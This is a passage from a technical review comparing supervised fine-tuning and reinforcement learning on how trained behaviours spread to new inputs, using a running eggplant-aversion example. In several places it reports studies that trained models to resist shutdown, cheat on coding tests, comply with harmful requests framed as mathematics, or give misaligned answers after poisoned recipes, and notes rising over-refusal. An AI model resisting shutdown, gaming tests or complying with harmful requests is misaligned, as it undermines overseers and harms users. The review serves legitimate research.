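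Agarwal did not run an SFT version of this test. SFT examples could easily include both kinds of list for every dish, so a model trained with SFT might learn the distinction that this reward failed to teach.

### Risk aversion learned from the model's own text

Dhoot and colleagues compared SFT on worked gambles with a method that trains a model on its own text but uses no reward. They wrote a description of a cautious character and put it in the prompt of a fixed copy of the model, the teacher. A second copy, the student, answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the description. Training then moved the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The main test used two-option menus with numerical probabilities, and the training questions included none of these.

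On the two Qwen models, the method did much better than SFT when the test changed the format of the gambles. Averaged over four changed formats, the best students made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on supplied gambles with SFT or DPO. For the two Gemma models, however, the versions trained on supplied gambles did as well as the students or better. One Gemma student was also too cautious on every gamble near the borderline, turning down bets it should have taken.

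The Qwen lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the figures are for the best of twelve written descriptions. The students also learned from a general description of a character, while the SFT models learned from calculations about particular bets. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from training on the model's own text. It also has no RL arm, although the students, like models in RL, learned from text they wrote during training.

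### Predicting the effect of an edit

The remaining comparisons concern skills. They have right answers, so they measure rule transfer and not the spread of an aversion.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) trains models to predict their own behaviour. In the trained task, the model is given a question and a proposed edit to it, and estimates how likely the edit is to change its answer. The researchers measure the true likelihood by sampling the model's answers to both versions. In eight other tasks, the model predicts other aspects of its behaviour, such as how often its answers would have some feature, or what edit would change its answer.

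The skill score corrects for easy guesses. If edits change only 5% of a model's answers, a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. A model with the same accuracy has a skill of zero, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. The table gives the average skill over all nine tasks after training on just one.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | +0.108 |
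| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then RL | −0.110 | +0.104 |
| RL | +0.070 | +0.129 |

In both models, SFT lowered the average score relative to the untrained model, and RL raised it. The Llama figure for RL is the best of three versions, but the other two also scored above the untrained model, at +0.037 and +0.039. Running RL after SFT reversed most of the drop in Qwen and none of it in Llama.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two methods had not taught the task equally well. The SFT version of Llama scored 0.066 worse even on the task it was trained for. After SFT, scores improved on three of the eight other tasks and fell most on recalling an earlier statement of confidence and proposing an edit.

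Much of the loss came from gibberish answers, which scored zero. Every SFT example used the same form, giving the model's answers to both versions of the question and then a probability. Zeng and colleagues think the model could no longer produce the other forms that the tests require. RL protected against this directly, because its reward included 0.5 points for any answer in the requested format, on top of up to 1 point for accuracy. In separate runs that used RL on all the tasks together, Zeng and colleagues estimated that better predictions accounted for 88% of Qwen's improvement but only 45% of Llama's, with the rest coming from more answers being readable.

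Changing the form of the training examples does not seem to solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues tried six forms on Qwen, from a bare probability to a written explanation. The average skill ranged from −0.166 to +0.003, below the untrained model's +0.108. The form that gave the best predictions on the trained task was not the one that did the least damage to performance on other tasks.

### A robot arm

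The robot-arm comparison in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates changes of meaning from changes of appearance, which studies of text rarely do. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces movements. The study used OpenVLA, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and outputs each movement as a series of tokens.

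The simulated task was to put a named object on a plate. Training used 16 objects and 16 tables, and both methods started from a model already trained on 140 demonstrations. SFT used 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. The researchers tried up to 64,000, but performance had levelled off by then. RL used PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

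The table shows success rates for some of the tests, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show each rate divided by the same model's success rate under the training conditions.

| Change from training | SFT | RL | Share kept by SFT | Share kept by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Appearance: new table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Appearance: strong patterns over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
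| Appearance: strong patterns over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Meaning: instruction in new words | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Meaning: new object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Meaning: new receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| Execution: new starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Execution: object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

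RL was ahead in every row. Liu and colleagues describe the methods as comparable under visual changes, by which they mean that both kept a similar share of their success, about 82% over all five visual tests. RL kept more than supervised fine-tuning when the meaning changed, and far more when the movement had to change. Their detailed results also give RL a lead of nearly 16 points under the training conditions, although they describe the two models as comparable there.

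RL's advantage on meaning is smaller than it looks. The SFT model still picked up a new object 82% of the time and the RL model 88%, which is about 89% and 90% of their respective rates in training. The gap opened after the grasp, so most of the difference in that row reflects movement rather than understanding of the object's name. In one recorded case, the SFT model kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. In a harder test, the model had to pick up whichever of two new objects was named. The SFT model picked up the right one 66% of the time and the RL model 75%, so RL did have some advantage in following an unfamiliar name.

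The test with new instructions is the closest one here to a paraphrase test. Every training instruction had the form "put the carrot on the plate", and the test used 16 other forms, such as asking the robot to set the object down. RL kept a larger share of its success than supervised fine-tuning did. But the new instructions kept the name of the object, so the test didn't cover synonyms for it.

The large difference in execution has a simpler explanation. The planning program's demonstrations contained no mistakes, so the SFT model never saw how to recover from one, whereas the RL model made mistakes and practised recovering from them. Adding demonstrations of recovery to the SFT data might close part of the gap. The algorithm also mattered a great deal. GRPO and DPO learned poorly on this task, so PPO's success is weak evidence of how far GRPO would spread a behaviour.

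Online RL is much more resource-intensive than SFT, according to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). RL's gains also may not show up on a real robot. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes a small test in which OpenVLA had to close a drawer. A model trained only by SFT succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, and so did the same model after further RL in simulation. The RL version was quicker, while the SFT version tended to copy unnecessary habits from the human demonstrations, such as rotating the gripper before pushing.

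### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes Chu and colleagues' navigation and card-game experiments, and Wang and colleagues' experiments that produced emergent misalignment with both methods. For the three skills, "further" means more success under new conditions.

| Study | Behaviour | What the researchers matched | Which method spread it further | Was the spread wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
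| Agarwal | Leaving out five ingredients | Starting model; success on the trained behaviour came out equal, but the number of dishes differed | RL, to questions about what a chef would use | No |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Caution with gambles | Starting model, but not the training questions | Training on the model's own text, without a reward, for two Qwen models; supplied examples did as well or better for two Gemma models | Yes, apart from excessive caution |
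| Wang and colleagues | Wrong answers in narrow subjects | Some of the subjects, but not the models | Both caused broad misalignment; the results do not allow a ranking | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Predicting the effect of an edit | Starting model and trained task, but not success on it | RL; SFT lowered the average score | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Placing an object with a robot arm | Starting model and task, but not success in training | RL for changes of meaning and execution; about equal for appearance, relative to success in training | Yes |
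| Chu and colleagues | Card game and navigation | Starting model and estimated compute | RL | Yes |

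## Why the two methods spread behaviour differently

In Agarwal's recipe experiment, RL spread an aversion further than SFT did, and in the three studies of skills, RL also did better under new conditions. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these differences, but most concern skills or forgetting. Whether they apply to an aversion depends on how a training step changes the model's responses to inputs outside the training set.

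### One training step and an untrained input

Both methods move the parameters along a weighted sum of gradients. For prompts $x_i$ with texts $y_i$, weights $w_i$ and a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step, the new parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Now take a prompt $x'$ and an answer $y'$ from outside the training set, such as a request that mentions aubergine and a recipe that uses it. If the parameters move only a little, the log-probability of $y'$ changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

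$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\sum_i w_i\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of $\eta$. The dot product is the overlap between two texts. It is positive when parameter changes that make one text more likely also make the other more likely, and zero when the two are unrelated. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two parts of the formula to forces between objects, where the overlap is the similarity of two examples and the rest is the strength of the push.

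The overlap between two texts comes from the model, so SFT and RL would change the probability of the aubergine recipe by the same amount if they started from the same parameters and trained on the same text with the same weight. The methods differ in which texts they train on and how they weight them. SFT gives every supplied text a weight of 1, while RL weights the model's own texts by their advantages, which can be positive or negative. A negative weight reverses the effect, so penalising an eggplant recipe makes an aubergine recipe less likely if the two overlap positively.

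The overlap is also symmetric, so a training step on eggplant affects aubergine as much as an equally weighted step on aubergine affects eggplant. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a version of this symmetry and cites evidence that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, a tester could estimate overlaps before training. This is harder for a whole recipe, because it has hundreds of tokens and each token's context includes the recipe so far. For this reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to over-refusal, considers only the first token of the answer.

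### Eggplant, aubergine and a raincoat

A model with two parameters is enough to show the effect of the weights. Suppose a user offers an item and the model either uses it or leaves it out. Two invented numbers describe each item. The first measures how much the model treats the item as this particular vegetable, and the second is the same for everything a user might offer. The log odds of leaving an item out are

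$$z = -1.39 + \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the item's numbers and both parameters start at zero. The model therefore starts by leaving out every item 20% of the time.

The gradient for leaving an item out is the item's two numbers multiplied by 0.8, the probability of using it. The gradient for using the item is the same two numbers multiplied by −0.2. With a learning rate of 1, one SFT example that leaves out eggplant moves the parameters by 0.8 times eggplant's numbers, to (0.8, 0.4).

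For the RL step, suppose the model writes ten recipes and two of them leave out eggplant. Those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, and GRPO's advantages are +2 for the two and −0.5 for the others. The step, averaged over the ten recipes, is (2 × 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.2)/10 = 0.4 times eggplant's numbers. The eight penalised recipes contribute a fifth of this, in the same direction as the two rewarded ones.

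| Item | $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ | Change in log odds, SFT | Change in log odds, RL | Relative spread, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | 1, 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 1.00 |
| Aubergine | 0.8, 0.5 | +0.84 | +0.42 | 0.84 |
| Raincoat | 0, 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.20 |

The RL step is half as large, but the relative spread is the same. With a single trigger and only two possible answers, neither the weights nor the length of training can change that spread. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for RL with a KL penalty, in a simplified model with one training prompt. The change in log odds on another prompt always equals the change on the trained prompt times a fixed overlap coefficient. In that model, a stronger KL penalty weakens the final aversion to eggplant and to aubergine in the same proportion, so the relative spread doesn't change.

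This holds only for log odds. In percentage points, the relative spread to aubergine is 0.82 when training has reduced the use of eggplant from 80% to 50%, and 0.94 by the time eggplant reaches 5%.

The two methods give different results when the training set includes other requests. Suppose half of the prompts ask for packing lists and offer a raincoat, and the SFT answers to these are samples from the original model, which leaves the raincoat out one time in five. The RL reward depends only on eggplant, so every packing list scores the same and has no effect on the model. Under RL, the spread to the raincoat is still 0.20. Under SFT, training on the packing lists corrects the model once it starts to leave the raincoat out more than one time in five. As the aversion to eggplant nears completion, $\theta_2$ returns towards zero, the spread to the raincoat disappears, and the spread to aubergine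 falls to 0.80. A KL penalty on the packing lists would limit the spread under RL in a similar way.

This is close to Agarwal's explanation that the ordinary cooking text in the SFT recipes preserved more of what the model knew. There is also evidence that narrow training affects all inputs, as $\theta_2$ does in the example. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to a model's activity makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data, even though the random text is unrelated to that data.

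### Similar prompts change in similar ways

If overlap matters, fine-tuning should have similar effects on inputs that the model represents similarly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. Before and after fine-tuning, they recorded internal activity at the last token of each prompt, before the model responded.

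The researchers found the 128 directions in which the original model's activity varied most across the training prompts. They measured each test prompt's overlap with the training prompts as the share of its activity that lay along those directions. They then checked how well the changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts could reconstruct the change on each test prompt.

In the network's middle layer, a curve based on overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well this worked, compared with about 3% for random directions. The relationship was much weaker elsewhere in the network, explaining 26% in the last layer. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens instead of using the last one reduced the middle-layer figure to 25%.

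These figures describe changes in internal activity, and similar internal changes need not lead to similar answers. Another analysis did predict behaviour: internal activity before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful or misaligned the answers to different questions were afterwards. But that analysis used only the test prompts and did not compare them with the training prompts, so it may only have identified questions that tend to get bad answers after any such training.

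The experiments used SFT with small add-on matrices and did not test RL. Even if they had, the overlap would initially be the same for both methods because it is measured on the original model. The overlap therefore cannot by itself explain why one method would spread an aversion to eggplant further than the other, though it may help a tester predict whether the aversion will reach aubergine before bread.

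### How far training moves the model

RL and SFT may spread behaviour differently because RL changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. RL usually reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence.

They studied this most closely with a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image, so the network can solve the task in many ways. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and its loss of accuracy on those pictures measured forgetting. In one SFT version, every even image was labelled 0 and every odd image 1. In another, even images were labelled 0 or 4 and odd images 1 or 5.

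A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. RL and both SFT versions fell on this curve, even though the two SFT versions forgot different amounts at the same accuracy. The size of the parameter changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran two controls to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of how far it moves the model. In the first, they calculated which correct labels would move the network least from its original answers, then used those labels for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with RL. In the second, they used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's balance of new learning and forgetting. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers the model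 learned to give, and SFT could produce the same advantage.

RL tends towards solutions close to the original model because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model has to name a vegetable, and a rule gives zero reward for "eggplant" and equal reward for any other answer.

| Model | Eggplant | Aubergine | Zucchini | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
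| Nearest solution | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.69 |
| SFT on examples that always name zucchini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 |

The nearest solution removes "eggplant" and keeps the ratio of the other answers the same. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the nearest solution under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Their result predicts that RL would make the model answer "aubergine" more often here, while SFT would remove that answer because the examples never include it.

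However, the nearest solution must be one that the model can reach. If a network represents eggplant and aubergine similarly, removing one may be hard without reducing the other. A preference for small changes and a strong overlap between synonyms therefore have opposite effects on how far the behaviour spreads, and the theorem does not determine which effect is larger.

Measuring divergence also needs care when a model is trained to avoid an answer. The theorem and the table use the KL divergence of the trained model from the original, but the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, which grows without limit as a previously common answer disappears. If training reduced eggplant from 1% to 0.1% of answers and kept the other answers in the same proportions, this second divergence would rise from 1.61 to 2.76, although aubergine would stay at about 40%. So comparing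 two models' divergences is informative only if they avoid eggplant equally often.

How far SFT moves a model from the original also depends on who or what wrote the training answers. In the language-model experiments, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the science answers, so SFT pulled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model towards other models' ways of writing. Agarwal's SFT examples were the model's own recipes with a few ingredients replaced, so they were probably close to what the original model would write. RL's tendency to make small changes is therefore little reason to expect that SFT had more side effects than RL in that experiment.

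### Style can change meaning

Even if every SFT answer is correct, the model also learns how its author phrases things. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, used a simple mathematical model to show how phrasing can affect which answer a model gives. Several phrasings can express the same answer, as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" do. There are two possible answers, each with the same number of phrasings, and the model picks the phrasing with the highest score. It gives the second answer when

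$$\Delta\alpha\cdot x + \max_{a\in A_1}\beta_a\cdot x - \max_{a\in A_0}\beta_a\cdot x > 0$$

Here $x$ is the prompt's representation, $\Delta\alpha$ determines how strongly the prompt favours the second answer over the first, and $\beta_a$ is an extra preference for phrasing $a$. $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the phrasings of the first and second answer. A strong enough preference for one phrasing can therefore reverse the answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of leaving an item out, which it always says in the same words, and a 60% chance of using it, split equally among three phrasings. Its most likely response leaves the item out, because each phrasing that uses the item has only a 20% chance.

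Liang and colleagues prove that, for the same model and prompt, SFT and RL change $\Delta\alpha$ in the same direction. The RL change is the SFT change multiplied by the probability of the correct answer. In the eggplant example that factor would be 0.2, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised it to 0.5. If the phrasing preferences start at zero, RL leaves them there, because its reward is the same for every phrasing of a correct answer, but SFT learns them from the examples. On average, they grow partly in the direction of the mean training prompt, so what the training prompts have in common becomes tied to the author's favourite phrasing.

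When a model that has perfectly learned one task is trained on a second, SFT introduces errors on both tasks if the second task's average prompt is not zero and that task's author prefers a particular phrasing more strongly for one answer than for the other. RL introduces none. The theorem applies to exact averages over all possible prompts. In simulations with 25 random prompts per task, RL also made errors, though fewer than SFT at every learning rate.

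For SFT on exact averages, the errors disappear with enough training at a small enough learning rate. The gap in exact averages also disappears if the author uses all phrasings equally or if the average prompt is zero. The study did not use a language model, and in a real one prompt representations also change during training.

This suggests that the eggplant aversion could spread through a shared opening sentence, without relying on related vegetables or synonyms. If all the SFT examples that leave eggplant out open with the same sentence, the model may learn to open its answers to recipe requests in general that way, and then leave eggplant out as the examples did. The effect should be stronger when the examples are written by a model other than the one being trained.

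### New features or existing ones

The methods may also differ in what they change inside the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen models on the same mathematics problems with each method. They used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that represents the activity of several models using one shared list of features. A feature that matters in the trained model but barely matters in the original is specific to the training.

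SFT quickly produced many such features and suppressed some of the original model's. The most distinctive ones appeared early and remained prominent. RL produced far fewer, and the most distinctive ones kept changing until late in training. The models also differed outside mathematics, with one original model scoring 77.6% on a test of common sense, its RL version 76.1% and its SFT version 30.1%.

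To find out which features helped the RL models on other subjects, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the original model got wrong. Across five tests, 50 features in one model and 16 in the other were consistently more active in the RL version. Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and test. When the features were amplified in the original models, those models answered 12.5% to 56% of these questions correctly.

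This is causal evidence, but the choice of questions makes it look stronger than it is. The RL model started with a perfect score on these questions and the original model with zero, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the original's. On a test with four options, a model that switches from a wrong answer to another option at random will be right a third of the time. Several of the reported gains are about that size or smaller. A fair comparison would be to disturb the same number of randomly chosen features and measure how much the scores change.

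The features may also have more to do with the form of an answer than with reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that RL's changes are small, gradual and concentrated in formatting features near the end of the network. Steering those features recovers about 80% of RL's gain. One of the original models that Shi and colleagues used scored 20.1% on the five-option common-sense test, and its RL version scored 50.5%. The original model's score is about what guessing would give, which could mean that it was not answering in a usable form.

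Studies disagree somewhat about how concentrated RL's parameter changes are. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the single most important component of the parameter change recovers over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that both SFT and RL changed the parameters in as many independent directions as possible. Both findings can be true if most of those directions have almost no effect on the model's answers.

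If RL mainly adjusts the model's existing features, an aversion to eggplant might use a feature for vegetables of that kind and easily spread to aubergine. SFT might instead create a narrower feature for eggplant in recipes. Because a small adjustment to a broad feature can affect many inputs, RL could spread the aversion further than SFT, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for small changes would predict.

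However, SFT can also use broad features, as it did in the experiments with Israeli dishes and the emoji maze. In the feature study, the SFT models learned from a teacher's worked solutions, whereas the RL models learned from their own, so many of the new features may represent the teacher's way of reasoning. Training an SFT model on the RL model's solutions would help to separate the effect of the text from that of the method.

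### When the two methods should agree

There is also an argument that the methods should not differ at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider two ways to learn from pairs of better and worse answers. One trains the model directly on the pairs, as DPO does, and the other trains a reward model on them and then uses RL. The second method adds no information about people's preferences, because the reward model gets all its information about them from the same pairs.

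One theorem shows that both methods produce the same model under three conditions. The reward model and the language model must be able to express the same set of preferences, the optimisation must be perfect, and the RL objective must reward varied answers instead of closeness to an original model. A second theorem allows a penalty for moving away from the original model, but assumes that the language model can represent the best solution exactly.

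They also show that the simplest form of a method called SPIN has the same average update as SFT. SPIN trains on supplied answers with positive weights and on the model's own answers with negative ones, but equal weights on all of the model's own answers cancel out on average. Negative weights therefore affect the average update only if they depend on what the answer contains, as they do when a reward penalises eggplant.

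The theorems don't cover Agarwal's comparison, because a rule that detects five ingredients and a set of edited recipes contain different information. But the theorems do show that the name of the method doesn't by itself explain why two fine-tuned models differ. There must also be a difference in the information the models received, the solutions available to them or the process used to find one.

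In practice, a gap remained even when Swamy and colleagues matched nearly everything between the two arms of their experiment. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using DPO in both arms. One arm learned from the original pairs of summaries. In the other, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The second arm consistently did better when GPT-4o judged the summaries, leading by 10 to 12 percentage points in one comparison. Using nearly three times as many posts barely helped, so the advantage does not seem to come from having more training pairs.

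One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a simple standard, and RL then needs to consider only models that do well by it. Training directly on the pairs means searching among many more possibilities. If so, the gap between the methods should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and it nearly did in two tests. With two-word summaries, training on the model's own samples added at most about one percentage point. It added nothing when the reward was the number of words shared with a particular human summary, which a judge could not count without knowing that summary.

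If this explanation is right, how much SFT and RL differ in spreading an aversion should depend on the kind of answer the test requires. If the model only has to name a vegetable, choosing an answer is about as simple as judging one, so the two methods should differ little. The gap could be larger if the model has to write a whole recipe. How the aversion spreads would then depend on which simple standard fits the training data. "No eggplant" and "no nightshades" are both simple, but the second would also rule out tomatoes.

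### Small changes and wide generalisation

Distinguishing between retention, rule transfer and spread partly resolves an apparent contradiction: RL stays closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does, yet also generalises more widely.

Training can preserve a model's old abilities while also transferring a learned rule to new inputs, and either effect can raise the score on a test of generalisation. In the street-navigation test by Chu and colleagues, the starting model could already follow most of the new directions, so the collapse after SFT was the loss of an old ability. RL changed the model less, so it could have scored higher just by preserving that ability.

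This does not explain why RL improved on the starting model. Some of what RL reinforced must also have been useful under the new rule. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which more varied RL training favours reasoning that earns reward in many environments over habits that work in only one environment. The toy model is about reward-seeking, but the same selection could favour a general way of reading directions. Gradient updates from different tasks add up where they overlap and partly cancel where they conflict. A run on recipe requests alone would have much less variety.

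A model's closeness to the original does not determine how far a behaviour spreads, because closeness is an average over the training prompts. Two models can be equally close to the original on requests for eggplant recipes and still differ on questions about aubergine or about what a chef would use. The forgetting tests also covered subjects such as general knowledge and coding, which have little overlap with most new tasks. Synonyms overlap with the trigger more than almost anything else does, so even a small change to the model could affect them strongly. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

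That leaves Agarwal's result without a tested explanation. The content of the SFT recipes may be the cause, but RL may also simply have moved this model further, despite the KL penalty.

Using SFT to train a model on an RL model's output could help to show whether the recipes or the scores cause the spread. A tester would fine-tune the original Llama model on recipes written by the finished RL model, stop when it avoids the five ingredients as often as the RL model does, and ask it what a chef would use. If it also leaves out the butter, the recipes are enough to produce the spread. If it still mentions butter, the cause is more likely to be the scores, including the penalties for recipes that the finished RL model no longer writes. Measuring the KL divergence of all three models on the same recipe requests would show whether the model with the largest divergence also spread the aversion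 furthest.

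## Widening or narrowing the spread

A test may show that a model avoids eggplant but still uses aubergine, or that it now leaves out most vegetables. The developer can then change what the training answers contain, which prompts the model trains on, or what the reward scores. Few of the experiments below trained an aversion, and most used only one of the two methods, so they are a better guide to what to try than to how large the effect will be.

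### Training on the reason for a behaviour

Including a reason in the example answers can widen the spread. If every recipe leaves out eggplant and gives the reason that it is a nightshade, the model may also leave out tomatoes, which are nightshades too. If the reason given is that eggplant is bitter, the model may leave out radicchio instead.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler behaviour. They used SFT to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to box its final answers to mathematics questions. They then asked it other kinds of question, such as what to buy as a gift, and counted the boxed answers.

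| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| A sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence in the last row produced 62% as much gain as the reason did, although it has nothing to do with boxes. Other neutral sentences gave rates of 21.5% or more. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The sentence may become part of the trigger, as fixed opening lines did in the experiments on conditionalisation. The training answers always pair the sentence with a box, so a model that has learned to write the sentence in every answer supplies its own trigger. The same process may account for part of the gain from the reason. A developer who tries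 this method therefore needs a second run with a neutral sentence to measure how much the content of the reason contributes.

Two further experiments used fuller reasoning. GPT-4.1 wrote answers that showed concern for animals, or that argued against shutting the model down, and then rewrote them to make the rationale more explicit. A "stripped" version replaced that rationale with ordinary practical reasons. On new prompts about animals, models trained with the rationale showed more concern than models trained on the stripped version, and they still answered coding questions normally. Models trained on the most explicit rationale also resisted shutdown most strongly. Because the stripped answers still contained reasons, these experiments compare kinds of reasons and do not show the effect of giving none.

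GPT-4.1's rewrites strengthened both behaviours more than the trained model's own rewrites did, but they also lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions more. In a related experiment on a larger Qwen model, most of this kind of loss disappeared when the training data also included ordinary prompts with the model's own answers. Adding those prompts only after the main training also restored the score but weakened the behaviour.

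All of these experiments used SFT. The closest evidence for RL is in *Shallow Beliefs*, where Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained a Llama model on invented documents that linked cheating on coding tests with particular ethical stances. They then used GRPO to teach the model to cheat, and the models that learned to cheat also showed those stances. By analogy, a developer who wanted a model to avoid every nightshade could train it on documents about cooks who do, then reward it only for leaving out eggplant. The same study found that documents could not remove an association the model already had, so this method may not work for narrowing the spread.

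### Rewarding a trait in many settings

If a developer can describe a broad behaviour but has no ideal answers for the model to imitate, RL can reward the behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, did this at OpenAI for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user wants to make the lights on a fleet of warehouse robots look brighter before a visit, and a good response avoids updating every robot's software for a cosmetic change.

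These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mixture. The trait model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

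A second model was a stricter test of transfer between domains, because its 5% came only from conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on general misalignment questions rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance.

The most useful control kept the 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative tests, the control model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the trait model improved significantly on seven. The reward was therefore responsible for the spread, since extra practice with difficult conversations was not enough to produce it.

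The trait model also refused more often, which is the side effect to look for when RL spreads an aversion to more inputs. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The extra refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered.

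These results are limited as evidence about spread. The tests differ from the training in subject and format, but many measure honesty, which the reward also covered, so some are closer to the training than they look. The study also had no SFT arm trained on good answers to the same conversations, so it cannot show whether RL was necessary.

### Training on near neighbours

To keep a model's aversion to eggplant from spreading to zucchini, a developer can add training prompts that offer zucchini as an ingredient. SFT pairs these prompts with recipes that use the zucchini, while RL gives less reward to recipes that leave it out. With GRPO, each prompt needs enough rollouts to include some of these omissions early, when the spread is just beginning.

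Under SFT, Xue and colleagues reduced over-refusal with harmless requests built from the harmful ones. Dubiński and colleagues show what kind of boundary such contrasts can produce. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. It did give some when the question mentioned the sea:

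| Question | General version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical dinner guests | 0% | 1.4% |

The safe recipes taught the model to treat fish differently from other food, and the harmful behaviour stayed limited to fish. It did spread beyond recipes, since none of these questions is a request for one. At least 70% of the recipes in every mixture tested were safe, so the experiment doesn't show how far the behaviour would have spread without the safe ones. A developer who adds zucchini prompts should test the model on ingredients that the added prompts leave out, and on eggplant in other contexts, such as gardening.

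In RL, penalising a behaviour on similar inputs has had mixed results in keeping it from spreading. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests mostly when they were framed as mathematics, by penalising compliance when the requests were stated plainly. Agarwal, however, failed to keep an aversion from spreading beyond the model's own choices.

A developer who can't list the neighbouring inputs might use a KL penalty to discourage any change on unrelated prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared this with other methods in nine SFT setups where the data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. The KL penalty did worst overall of the four existing methods, even at its best strength for each setup. The comparison counted a method as successful only if the wanted trait still spread, so the penalty might do better for a developer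 who wants no spread at all.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

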